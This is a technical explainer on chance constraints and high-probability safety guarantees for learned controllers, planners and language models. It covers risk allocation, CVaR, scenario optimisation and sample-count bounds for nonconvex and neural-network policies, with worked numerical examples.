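# Chance constraints and high-probability safety guarantees for learned controllers and planners

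## What does a chance constraint promise?

A chance constraint requires that the probability of a stated failure be no higher than a small, chosen limit. Engineers use it when ruling out failure would be impossible or far too expensive, and when good average performance could still allow rare disasters. The idea began in industrial planning in the 1950s. It is now used in power plant scheduling, spacecraft trajectory design, motion planning for cars and robots and, more recently, work on language models.

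Many of these newer systems learn their behaviour from data. The founders of the subject mostly took the probabilities as known, but the builder of a learned controller usually has to estimate how often it will fail from a finite number of trials, and the estimate can be wrong. A guarantee for such a system therefore involves two probabilities, the probability that the controller fails in operation and the probability that the estimated failure rate is wrong. Much confusion comes from treating them as one.

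### The constraint itself

A policy is the rule by which a controller, planner or language model chooses actions from what it observes. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The user then picks out a failure event, meaning the set of trajectories that count as unacceptable: for a drone, perhaps, every flight in which it touches a wall. The chance constraint is

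P(failure) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerated failure probability. The probability covers whatever is random in a run, such as the starting position, gusts of wind and any randomness in the policy's own choices.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, write the same condition as a requirement that the decision be safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Their planner minimizes the objective subject to this condition, and they give 0.05 or less as a typical ε. Setting ε to zero would again require the plan to be safe under every possible outcome, which they say leads to overly conservative plans.

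The probability P in a chance constraint depends on which runs are counted together. If one trip in ten is foggy, a car that fails on 10% of foggy trips and never in clear weather fails on 1% of all trips. It meets a 1% limit over all trips, but its failure rate in fog is ten times that limit. For language models, the limit can apply to a population of prompts or to each prompt separately. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the risk R(x) for each input x not exceed a budget ε(x). *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise bounds the probability of a harmful output on one fixed prompt. The paper's reason is that training a model to avoid undesired responses makes them rarer but does not reduce their probability to zero.

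### From heating oil to joint constraints

Chance-constrained programming grew out of a scheduling problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which made, stored and distributed heating oil for a demand that depended on the weather. The first model treated nature as the opponent in a game and prepared for its worst permitted move. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that this unrealistically credited the weather with a "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to supply all demand, but some cold spells would require more oil than it could deliver, and an investigation found that this had happened several times before. The modellers wanted to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", so they described the weather with a probability distribution and used a chance constraint instead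 of the strict rule.

Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) set out the approach for planning over time. Its plans are decision rules, or policies in the sense above, which map what the planner has observed to what it does next. Charnes and Cooper (1963) summed up the idea in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits".

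The early chance constraints were individual, meaning that each requirement had its own limit. *Pattern-Based Modeling and Solution of Probabilistically Constrained Optimization Problems* (Lejeune, 2010) points out that such limits make each part of a system reliable to a given level, but not the system as a whole. If each of ten oil depots independently has a 1% probability of running short, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

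A joint chance constraint applies the probability limit to that combined event. Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) gave the first analysis of such constraints and, by Lejeune's account, assumed that the random quantities were independent. Prékopa dropped the assumption in 1970. Independence would be a bad assumption for the oil company, because a cold front raises demand at all ten depots together, and multiplying ten separate probabilities then gives the wrong answer.

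### Average cost and probability of failure

Much research on safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, limits an average rather than a probability. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step of a run has a reward and a cost, and the learner seeks the highest expected reward among policies whose expected total cost stays below a set limit.

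Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 on every run, and another has a cost of 0 on 99% of runs and 100 on the remaining 1%. Both have an average cost of 1, so any limit on the average either allows both or rules out both. If failure means a cost above 10, the first policy never fails and the second fails on 1% of runs.

When costs cannot be negative, limiting the average cost also limits the probability of a high cost, but only loosely. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold is at most the average divided by that threshold. An average of 1 therefore caps the probability of a cost above 10 at 10%. To guarantee 1% this way, the user would have to require an average of at most 0.1, which would rule out a policy whose cost is always 1, even though that policy never exceeds 10.

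*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety by expected accumulated cost and notes that this does not guarantee that every realised trajectory is safe. Lu and Yi (2026) address the same gap in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* by requiring that the total cost of a trajectory stay within its budget with probability at least 1 − ε. They also explain that many researchers constrain the expected cost because it adds up step by step, which keeps the optimisation simple. The probability of exceeding a budget depends on the whole trajectory, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

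A limit on the probability of failure ignores how bad a failure is. A policy whose cost is 11 on 1% of runs has the same failure probability as one whose cost is a million on 1% of runs. An optimiser may also use the allowed failures to lower its cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports controllers that actively cause violations because violating lowers the cost. In the simplest of its test environments, over 1,000 simulated runs, the standard controller's average cost was 0.96 on unsafe runs and 16.38 on safe ones. The paper's alternative optimises only the cost of the safe runs, so that failing has no advantage. The average cost of safe runs then stayed about the same (16.23), while that of unsafe runs rose to 6.85. The averages imply that around two runs in five were unsafe under either controller, so the experiment used a very loose limit. With a small ε the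 incentive would still exist, but the controller could act on it less often.

### One step or the whole run

A chance constraint can limit the probability of failure at one time step or over a whole trajectory. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes three kinds. An individual constraint limits the probability of violating one requirement at one time step, a stage-wise constraint limits the probability of violating any requirement at one time step, and a mission-wide constraint limits the probability of violating any requirement at any time step. According to the paper, "joint chance constraint" commonly refers to both the stage-wise and mission-wide kinds, so the term alone does not identify which one a system satisfies.

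The difference is large on long runs. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Without independence between steps, a 0.1% risk of failure per step puts almost no limit on the risk over a whole run. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a controller fail at every step of one run in a thousand, and it never fails otherwise. The risk is then 0.1% per step and 0.1% per run. If every run instead has 1,000 steps and exactly one failure, at a random step, the risk per step is still 0.1%, but the risk per run is 100%.

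A designer who does not know how failures at different steps depend on each other can use Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Limiting the failure probability to 0.001% at each of 1,000 steps therefore limits it to 1% for the whole run, whatever the dependence. This bound is conservative because failures tend to cluster. A vehicle in trouble at one step is likely to be in trouble at the next, so the sum counts a single incident many times. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) concludes that enforcing a mission-wide level through per-step limits becomes very conservative on long missions because it neglects this correlation over time.

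The same reasoning gives a way to turn a limit on an average into a limit on probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs of T + 1 steps and charges 1 − ε/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and −ε/(T + 1) for each safe one. Over a run the charges add up to the number of unsafe steps minus ε. Requiring the expected sum to be at most zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below ε. Every failed run contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of failure is at most ε as well. (Many learning algorithms discount later costs, and the result then holds up to an excess that vanishes as the discounting does.)

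Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per run below 0.01 also keeps the probability of failure below 0.01, but the converse is false. If a failed run contains 50 unsafe steps on average, a policy that fails on 0.1% of runs has an expected count of 0.05. It exceeds the limit on the count even though the user would tolerate failure on 1% of runs. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) also limits the expected number of violations in motion planning, rather than the probability that any occurs.

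Replanning can break a risk limit on the whole run even when every plan satisfies it. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives a counterexample in which a car must drive through two curves as fast as it can while keeping the total probability of a crash within 10%. The first plan uses the entire 10% by taking the first curve at speed 100, then slows to 70 for the second. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner allows another 10% and takes the second at 90. If the crash probability on that curve is also 10%, the probability of a crash over the whole run is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

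### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Anyone who knew the true probabilities could check every claim so far by calculation. When the probabilities have to come from data, there is also a certification error, δ.

Suppose a company builds a delivery robot and will tolerate failure on 1% of trips. It can't observe the robot's true failure probability directly, so it records a set of test trips and approves the robot if the record is good enough. A robot that really fails on 3% of trips may pass by luck. The certification error, δ, caps the probability of that mistake. With δ at 5%, if many companies each tested such a robot on fresh trips, no more than about one in twenty would approve it.

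In the phrase "99% safe with 95% confidence", the 99% is 1 − ε and refers to trips in operation, while the 95% is 1 − δ and refers to the draw of the test data. More test trips can reduce δ, or support a smaller ε at the same δ, but they don't make the robot safer. The probability that an approved robot is safe need not be 95%, because it depends on how many of the robots tested are bad. A company that tested only bad robots would be wrong every time it approved one, however small its δ.

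Some procedures use the data to set a safety margin and always return a policy. δ is then the probability that the returned policy's failure probability exceeds its limit. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the policy fails in those cases; it might fail on 1.1% of runs or on all of them. In the worst case, the probability that a new run fails, over the randomness in both the data and the run, is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 6%.

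Notation makes the two probabilities easy to confuse. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026), on spacecraft trajectories, describes a tolerated failure probability of 0.001 as "99.9% confidence", although the number concerns the flight, not a sample of data. In Lu and Yi's main theorem, δ is the tolerated failure probability, ζ is the certification error, and ε is a shortfall in reward. A "high-probability" safety theorem may also not include a tolerated failure probability. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and model sampling, but it limits only expected cost, so rare runs with very high cost remain possible even if the learning went well.

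### Where the data come from

A value of δ is only as reliable as the assumptions about how the data arose. The simplest assumption is that the test runs are independent draws from one distribution, so once the distribution is known, the result of one run gives no information about the next. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that the joint distribution of the data stay the same when their order changes. For example, if we draw logs at random, without replacement, from a box of ten that contains a single crash, the draws are not independent, because the crash cannot come up twice. They are still exchangeable, because the crash is equally likely to turn up in any position. Successive moments of one flight are usually neither independent nor exchangeable, for example because the battery runs down.

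Even independent test runs can come from the wrong distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one the system encounters in operation. Suppose a car fails on 5% of wet trips and 0.1% of dry ones, and that wet roads account for 10% of test trips but 40% of trips in operation. Its failure probability is 0.59% in testing and 2.06% in operation, so the same car meets a 1% limit in testing and exceeds it in operation.

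The likelihood ratio measures such a difference by dividing an outcome's probability under one distribution by its probability under the other. For a wet trip, the ratio of operation to testing is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and for a dry trip it is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Weighting each wet test trip by 4 and each dry one by 2/3 corrects the test figure of 0.59% to 2.06%. This correction requires knowing the ratios, and it cannot work for conditions that never occur in testing, because the ratio would divide by zero. A new policy can also cause a shift by itself. For example, a car that has learned to drive in the rain will meet more wet road than the car that supplied the test data.

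## How can a planner optimise under a limit on failure probability?

A planner has to find the best plan whose failure probability is within the limit, so it needs that probability for every plan it considers, not just for one. Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so planners use substitutes that are easier to compute. Most of these substitutes are conservative, meaning that every plan they accept meets the true constraint, but they also reject some plans that would have met it.

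### Why the constraint is hard

The failure probability is an integral of the probability density over every disturbance that makes the plan fail. If three random numbers describe the wind at each of 20 time steps, the integral has 60 dimensions, and a grid with ten points along each dimension would have 10⁶⁰ points. The planner can instead simulate random runs and count the failures. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) points out that this takes too much computation when the limit ε is small. If a plan fails once in a million runs, the planner needs a million simulations, on average, to see one failure, and it would have to repeat them for each plan it compares.

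The failure probability of even a single linear constraint can be hard to compute. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Khachiyan on the constraint a·x ≤ b, where x is the plan and the entries of a vary uniformly and independently between fixed limits. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability that x violates this constraint in time polynomial in the number of entries and the number of digits of accuracy.

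The set of acceptable plans also tends to be nonconvex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. When the set and the cost are both convex, a planner that keeps making small improvements ends at the best plan. In a nonconvex set, it can get stuck at a plan that is better than nearby plans but not the best overall. Suppose a cold spell raises demand at oil depot A by 100 barrels on 1% of nights, and at depot B by 100 barrels on a different 1%. With ε = 1%, the company can hold 100 spare barrels at A or 100 at B, since either plan runs short on only 1% of nights. The plan halfway between them holds 50 at each depot and runs short on 2% of nights, which exceeds the limit.

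Some chance constraints have convex sets of acceptable plans. Prékopa proved this for a large family of problems with log-concave distributions, such as the normal distribution. But an efficient planner must also be able to compute the failure probability, and Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of convexity and a computable probability a "rare commodity".

### A safety margin from a wall

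The best-known case with both properties is a linear constraint with normally distributed errors. Suppose a robot must keep clear of a wall, and its position error towards the wall has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If it plans to pass at a distance m, it hits the wall when the error exceeds m. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so with ε = 1% the chance constraint becomes m ≥ 0.23 metres. The planner can enforce this as an ordinary deterministic constraint by treating the wall as 0.23 metres closer.

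The same step works in any number of dimensions. If the vector a in a·x ≤ b is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then a·x is normal with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx). The chance constraint is then exactly

μ·x + z√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. This constraint is convex whenever ε is at most one half, and standard solvers handle it quickly.

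The margin's reliability depends on the model of the errors. If the standard deviation is actually 0.12 m, the robot with a 0.23 m margin hits the wall on 2.6% of runs. The shape of the distribution matters more than its standard deviation, because the margin needed for a small ε depends on the tail, where engineers have the fewest observations.

Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that needs no assumption about shape. It states that a random quantity with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by k or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + k²). Setting this equal to ε and solving for k gives

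k = σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

For the robot, this is 0.1 × √99, or about 1.0 m, more than four times the normal margin.

A smaller margin would not cover every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose the robot slips 0.9 m towards the wall on one run in 82 and 1.1 cm away from it on the rest. Its error still has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m, but any margin below 0.9 m fails on 1.2% of runs. For the 0.23 m margin, Cantelli's inequality allows a failure probability of up to 15.6%. As the limit tightens, Cantelli's margin grows much faster than the normal margin. At ε = one in a million, it is 100 m, compared with 0.48 m for the normal margin.

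*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) builds the Cantelli margin into a controller that corrects a robot's commands at every step. The controller requires the expected safety score at the next step to exceed its minimum by √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, where ε is now the limit on failure probability for one step. Using Cantelli's inequality is also a simple case of planning against every distribution in a given set, which engineers do when they expect the environment to change.

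### Dividing the risk among constraints

A robot usually has many walls to avoid at many time steps, and the user cares about the probability of hitting any of them. By Boole's inequality, the planner can keep this probability within ε by giving each requirement its own limit, as long as the limits add up to ε. If the errors are normal, the margin grows slowly as these limits shrink. Splitting 1% equally over ten requirements leaves 0.1% for each and raises the margin from 0.23 m to 0.31 m. Over 1,000 requirements, each gets 0.001% and the margin is 0.43 m. With Cantelli's inequality, the split over 1,000 requirements would need a margin of almost 32 m.

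The margin can grow this slowly even when the error isn't normally distributed. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe a margin that depends on the number of constraints only through a logarithm. It applies to linear constraints in which the error is a sum of independent terms, each with mean zero and known limits. If term j lies between −cⱼ and cⱼ, and there are M constraints, a margin of √(2 ln(M/ε)) × √(c₁² + c₂² + …) on each constraint keeps the probability of any violation within ε.

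An equal split gives some requirements more risk than they use. Suppose the robot passes one narrow gap and nine open places where it has 0.5 m of clearance. The risk at each open place is about three in ten million, so together they use almost none of the 1%. With an equal split, the robot needs 0.31 m of clearance at the gap. If the planner assigns all the unused risk to the gap, 0.23 m is enough, so the robot may be able to pass through a gap that an equal split would rule out.

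Between 2008 and 2011, Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published path planners based on this principle. One method starts by splitting the allowed risk equally among the constraints and solving the planning problem. It then moves risk from the constraints that have room to spare to those that are restricting the plan, and solves again. Obstacles make planning harder because the robot can pass on either side, so the set of collision-free paths is nonconvex even without randomness. For an obstacle with flat faces, the planner chooses one face at each time step and keeps the robot on the outer side of it. Once it has made these choices, each remaining constraint only requires the robot to stay on one side of a flat boundary, with a margin.

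### Conditional value at risk

Risk allocation needs a formula for each separate probability. Another method replaces the failure probability with a convex upper bound. Let Z be the amount by which a run violates its requirement, so Z is positive when the run fails and negative when it has room to spare. The failure probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when Z is positive and 0 otherwise. The jump in this function makes the problem nonconvex.

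For any positive number t, the function max(0, 1 + Z/t) is at least as large as the step function, so its average is at least as large as the failure probability. It is also convex in Z. A plan therefore meets the chance constraint if some t makes

E[max(0, 1 + Z/t)] ≤ ε.

Nemirovski and Shapiro show that, apart from a change of scale, no other convex function gives a tighter bound of this type. They also show that the resulting condition is equivalent to requiring the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, to be at most zero. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of Z over the worst fraction ε of runs. In general, it is the smallest value of τ + E[max(0, Z − τ)]/ε over all τ. They credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with the idea of using CVaR as a convex substitute.

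For the robot with normal errors, the CVaR margin is 0.27 m, the average of the worst 1% of errors. At that distance the robot hits the wall on about 0.4% of runs. CVaR can be much more conservative in other problems. In the depot example, it rejects both cheap plans because each has a positive shortage on its worst 1% of nights, so the company would have to hold 100 spare barrels at both depots. Any convex constraint that excludes the unsafe plan halfway between the two cheap plans must also reject at least one of them, because a convex set containing both would contain the plan halfway between them.

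Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR takes account of how bad a failure is. If the robot has a 0.5% chance of slipping 5 m, a 1% chance constraint can ignore the slip entirely. The slip makes up half of the worst 1% of runs, so the CVaR margin is more than 2.5 m. A user worried about the speed of impact may prefer CVaR for this reason, but the extra margin has no value to someone who considers all collisions equally bad.

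The average in the CVaR condition can still be hard to compute, so Nemirovski and Shapiro also study replacing max(0, 1 + Z/t) with an exponential function. This bound is looser, but when the error is a sum of independent terms, the average of the exponential splits into a product of one-dimensional averages. For the robot, the exponential bound gives a margin of 0.30 m. The optimisation problem doesn't grow as ε shrinks, so the method stays practical for very rare failures, provided the engineer knows enough about each term's distribution.

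### The scenario approach

All of these margins require a known distribution, or at least a known mean, variance or set of limits. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, introduced a method that needs only samples. The planner draws N independent disturbances, called scenarios, and finds the plan with the lowest objective value that is safe under all of them. The resulting problem has a finite number of ordinary constraints.

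For the wall, this means recording N position errors and taking the largest as the margin. The robot exceeds some error size on exactly 1% of runs, and the margin is too small only if all N recorded errors fall below that size. Each does so with probability 0.99, so all N do with probability 0.99ᴺ, which is just under one in a million for 1,375 samples. In the two-probability guarantee, ε is then 1% and δ is one in a million.

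The calculation doesn't use the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are normal, the largest of 1,375 is typically about 0.33 m. For the robot that slips 0.9 m on one run in 82, the samples will almost certainly include a slip, so the margin will be 0.9 m. Doubling the number of samples from 688 to 1,375 reduces δ from one in a thousand to one in a million. Reducing ε takes many more samples, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. A limit of 0.1% would take 13,809.

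Most plans have more than one adjustable number. Let d be the number of decision variables, and suppose that the cost and every sampled constraint are convex. In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the violation probability V, the chance that a new disturbance makes the plan fail, satisfies

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

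where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, as for the wall.

The proof depends on support constraints. A sample is a support constraint if removing it would change the optimal plan. For the wall, only the largest error is one. In a convex problem with d variables there are at most d, however many samples the planner draws. (On a flat map, for example, the best point typically sits in a corner where two constraints meet, and the others could go without moving it.)

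Suppose first that there are always exactly d support constraints. Take any m samples and pick out a group of d. If the plan computed from those d alone has violation probability v, it is safe under the other m − d samples with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ, and in that case the group is the support group. There are C(m, d) possible groups and exactly one of them is the support group, so their probabilities must add up to one:

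C(m, d) × E[(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ] = 1, for every m from d upwards.

Only one distribution of v satisfies all these equations, the one in which P(v ≤ s) = sᵈ. It has density d·sᵈ⁻¹, so with N samples the probability that the final plan's violation exceeds ε is

C(N, d) × ∫ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵈ d·sᵈ⁻¹ ds, integrated from ε to 1.

This integral equals the binomial sum. Campi and Garatti then show that problems with fewer support constraints can only do better.

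For ten variables, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires 2,942 samples, compared with 8,675 under an earlier bound. In an illustration with three variables, Campi and Garatti fit the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. With probability of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip covers at least 99% of the underlying distribution. The earlier bound gave a meaningless confidence of −47.4 for this example. The improvement matters when reading older criticisms of the method. In 2006, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculated that 200 variables with ε and δ both at 1% would require 285,063 samples, but the later formula requires about 23,000.

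In predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, each scenario can be a sampled disturbance trajectory over the whole planning horizon, as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026). A plan passes a scenario only if it is safe at every step, so the guarantee covers the joint constraint directly. The planner doesn't have to divide the risk between steps, and the samples reflect how failures at different steps depend on each other. Longer plans still need more trajectories because d grows with the number of steps. A plan of 20 steps with two inputs at each has 40 variables and requires about 7,700 trajectories at ε = 1% and δ = one in a million.

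Mestres and colleagues compared several of these methods in a simulation of a four-legged robot walking along a corridor for 20 steps. Each step had a failure limit of 10% and, for the methods based on data, a δ of 1%. The scenario method needed 113 samples, while a method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in an average, needed 3,252. As the researchers increased the standard deviation of the disturbance, the Hoeffding method stopped finding any acceptable command at 0.13, Cantelli's at 0.16 and the scenario method at 0.21. But the scenario method was the slowest, taking 80 milliseconds per command compared with about 4 for the other two.

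All the methods failed much less often than their guarantees allowed, but the guarantees were weak. A 10% limit per step allows a failure probability of up to 88% over 20 steps. Only the Hoeffding version ran on a real robot, and it succeeded in four of five runs.

The main weakness of the scenario approach is still that its sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the engineer knows what kind of tail the errors have, the planner can learn from moderate disturbances and extrapolate to rare ones. Nemirovski and Shapiro mention a modified scenario method for normal and similar distributions whose sample size grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) analyses how fast the violation probability of a rescaled decision falls as ε approaches zero. Extrapolating this way saves samples but requires an assumption about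 the tail, which the original method was designed to avoid.

### Discarding samples and counting the ones that matter

The plain scenario method is often more cautious than required. Setting the margin to the largest of 1,375 errors gives an average failure probability of about 0.07%, far below the permitted 1%, because the method has to allow for unlucky samples. One extreme disturbance can also make the plan perform much worse on its objective.

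The planner can reduce its safety margin by discarding some samples. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* proves a guarantee for a plan optimised after some of the sampled constraints are removed. In the wall example, suppose the planner ignores the ten largest errors and uses the eleventh as its margin. The margin is too small only if at most ten of the N errors exceed the 1% level, so keeping δ at one in a million requires 3,431 samples. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin then falls from about 0.33 m to 0.27 m. With more than one variable, the bound also includes a factor to account for choosing which samples to discard after seeing them.

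A planner can also allow some slack in every sampled constraint and penalise the slack it uses. *Scen-Opt*, a software package for scenario optimisation (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), supports this option. Its upper bound on the risk remains valid, but the bound depends on a count of samples that includes every sample whose constraint the plan violates.

That number comes from "wait-and-judge" theory, in which the planner solves the problem first and then looks at how many samples determined the answer. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) describes these decisive constraints as a measure of the problem's complexity. If the smallest group that reproduces the plan has k members, the bound on its violation probability is 1 − t, where t solves

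(δ/N) × Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running over i from k to N − 1.

For the ten-variable problem with 2,942 samples and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ordinary bound on the violation probability is 1%. The wait-and-judge bound is 0.67% if only two samples turn out to matter and 1.21% if the maximum of ten do, so the user risks a slightly looser bound for the chance of a tighter one. Wooding and colleagues also give a lower bound on the violation probability, which can show that a plan is too cautious. The lower bound requires the extra assumption that there is only one possible support group, and they leave the user to judge whether this holds.

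Wait-and-judge bounds are most useful when data are hard to collect. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) mentions medical experiments and NASA tests, where a single data point can take months. It suggests that if the bound is too high, the user can collect more samples and solve again until it is low enough. However, each attempt has its own chance of producing a misleading certificate. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a procedure that fixes the sample size of every round in advance so that the total certification error stays within δ.

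### Why a neural network is different

For a neural network with a million parameters, d is one million, and the convex formula with ε = 1% and δ = one in a million gives about 100.5 million samples. Even that many samples would not provide the guarantee, because a network's constraints are not convex in its parameters and the number of support constraints can exceed d.

When the problem is not convex, the convex formula can badly underestimate the failure probability, even for a controller with a single parameter. That parameter could be a long decimal number whose digits list the exact gusts of wind that the controller will correct for. If the designer samples 1,375 gusts and writes them all into the number, the controller is safe under every sampled gust but fails under practically every new one. With d = 1, the convex formula would put its failure probability below 1%, when it is close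 to 100%. Every sample is a support constraint, since removing any of them changes the number.

A guarantee for nonconvex problems therefore has to count samples rather than parameters. Suppose a deterministic training procedure returns a policy that is safe under all N samples, and that running the procedure on only k of them would have returned exactly the same policy. For any particular group of k samples, the other N − k are fresh tests of the policy trained on that group. If its failure probability is above ε, it passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) groups of that size. Adding up their probabilities, and dividing δ equally over the N possible values of k below N, gives a valid limit whenever

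N × C(N, k) × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ δ.

If 20 samples out of 10,000 are enough to reproduce the policy, its failure probability is below 1.7% with δ = 10⁻⁶, regardless of how many parameters it has. The sharper wait-and-judge formula lowers this bound to 0.56% but needs more assumptions. In the version that Gallo and colleagues use, the policy must be the unique optimum of the sampled problem, which network training doesn't usually find.

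Counting samples helps little with ordinary training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly for every example, so leaving out any one of them changes the result. Then k equals N, and the only valid limit on the failure probability is 100%. Gallo and colleagues note that for nonconvex problems in general, k can be as large as N, so no sample size can guarantee a chosen risk in advance. Finding a small group of samples that gives the same solution can also require removing samples one by one and solving the whole problem again each time.

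Some nonconvex problems have enough structure to avoid this. Gallo and colleagues study constraints in which the uncertain quantity is only an added term, as when a power company must produce at least as much electricity as its customers demand. They schedule four generators over 24 hours using demand data from Spain. The problem is nonconvex because 384 of its 480 decision variables are on-or-off choices. But a schedule that meets the highest sampled demand in each hour meets the demand in every sample, and those hourly peaks come from at most 24 of the sampled days. The convex formula therefore applies with 24 in place of 480.

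The certificate is also fast to compute, since finding the peaks took half a millisecond, while searching for a support group by removing samples took an average of 4 hours and 33 minutes. The guarantee covers any schedule that meets the sampled demand, even one that isn't optimal. It is still fairly loose for the amount of data. Each run used about 360 days, for which the advance formula gives a limit of around 15% on the failure probability when δ is one in a million.

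Solvers often stop before reaching the optimum, so it matters whether a guarantee also covers suboptimal solutions. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) contrasts the convex theorem, which holds only for the global optimum, with the nonconvex theory, which holds for any feasible solution. In the paper's power-scheduling experiments, a suboptimal schedule always had a lower violation probability than the optimal one computed from the same samples. The optimum tends to lie at the limits set by the samples, so a new disturbance is more likely to make it violate a constraint.

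For learned systems, researchers have mostly applied scenario theory to something smaller than the network. *RKHS method for computing Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) uses the nonconvex theory to validate a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease along a system's trajectories shows that the system is stable. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use a second network to compress each observation into a short list of numbers. They then fit a linear function of those numbers to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and only its coefficients count as decision variables.

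Prashant and Easwaran report lower and upper risk bounds of 20% and 45% for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, after standard training. Extra training on the states where their safety boundaries disagreed reduced these to 9% and 18%. These risks are still far above 1%, and the true ones may be higher than reported because the printed formula can give too low a limit. With one coefficient (d = 1) and no violations, it gives a limit of zero for any number of samples N, while the exact limit is about ln(1/δ)/N.

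A simpler option is to train the network, fix its weights and then use new samples only to choose a safety margin around its output. The network's million parameters don't depend on the new samples, so the margin is the only decision variable, and 1,375 fresh errors again give ε = 1% with δ at one in a million. This works only if changing the margin doesn't change the errors. A new margin could change them by, for example, sending the robot over different ground. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that alter the distribution of the disturbances. Conformal prediction is also based on choosing a margin from held-out errors, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) examines how the two theories are connected.

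## How can a learned policy be trained or filtered to respect the limit?

A learned policy makes many decisions in one run, and each decision can depend on what has happened so far. A designer can limit the policy's failure probability by building the limit into training or by adding a filter that blocks dangerous actions while the policy runs. In both approaches, designers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process.

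### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Rewards and costs work as in the constrained version described earlier, but a chance-constrained Markov decision process limits the probability of a high total cost instead of the average:

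P(total cost > d) ≤ ε,

where d is the cost budget for a run.

The expected cost from a state is the cost of the next action plus the average expected cost from the states that may follow. This holds whatever the run has cost so far, so an algorithm can compute expected costs by starting at the last step and working backwards. The probability of exceeding a budget can't be computed this way, because it depends on how much of the budget the run has already used.

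Suppose a delivery robot passes three junctions. At each one it can take a shortcut, which saves a minute but scrapes the robot with probability 0.1. One scrape is acceptable but two are a failure, so each scrape counts as 1 against a budget of 1. A robot that always takes the shortcut saves three minutes and fails with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. A robot that stops taking shortcuts after its first scrape never fails and still saves 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 minutes on average.

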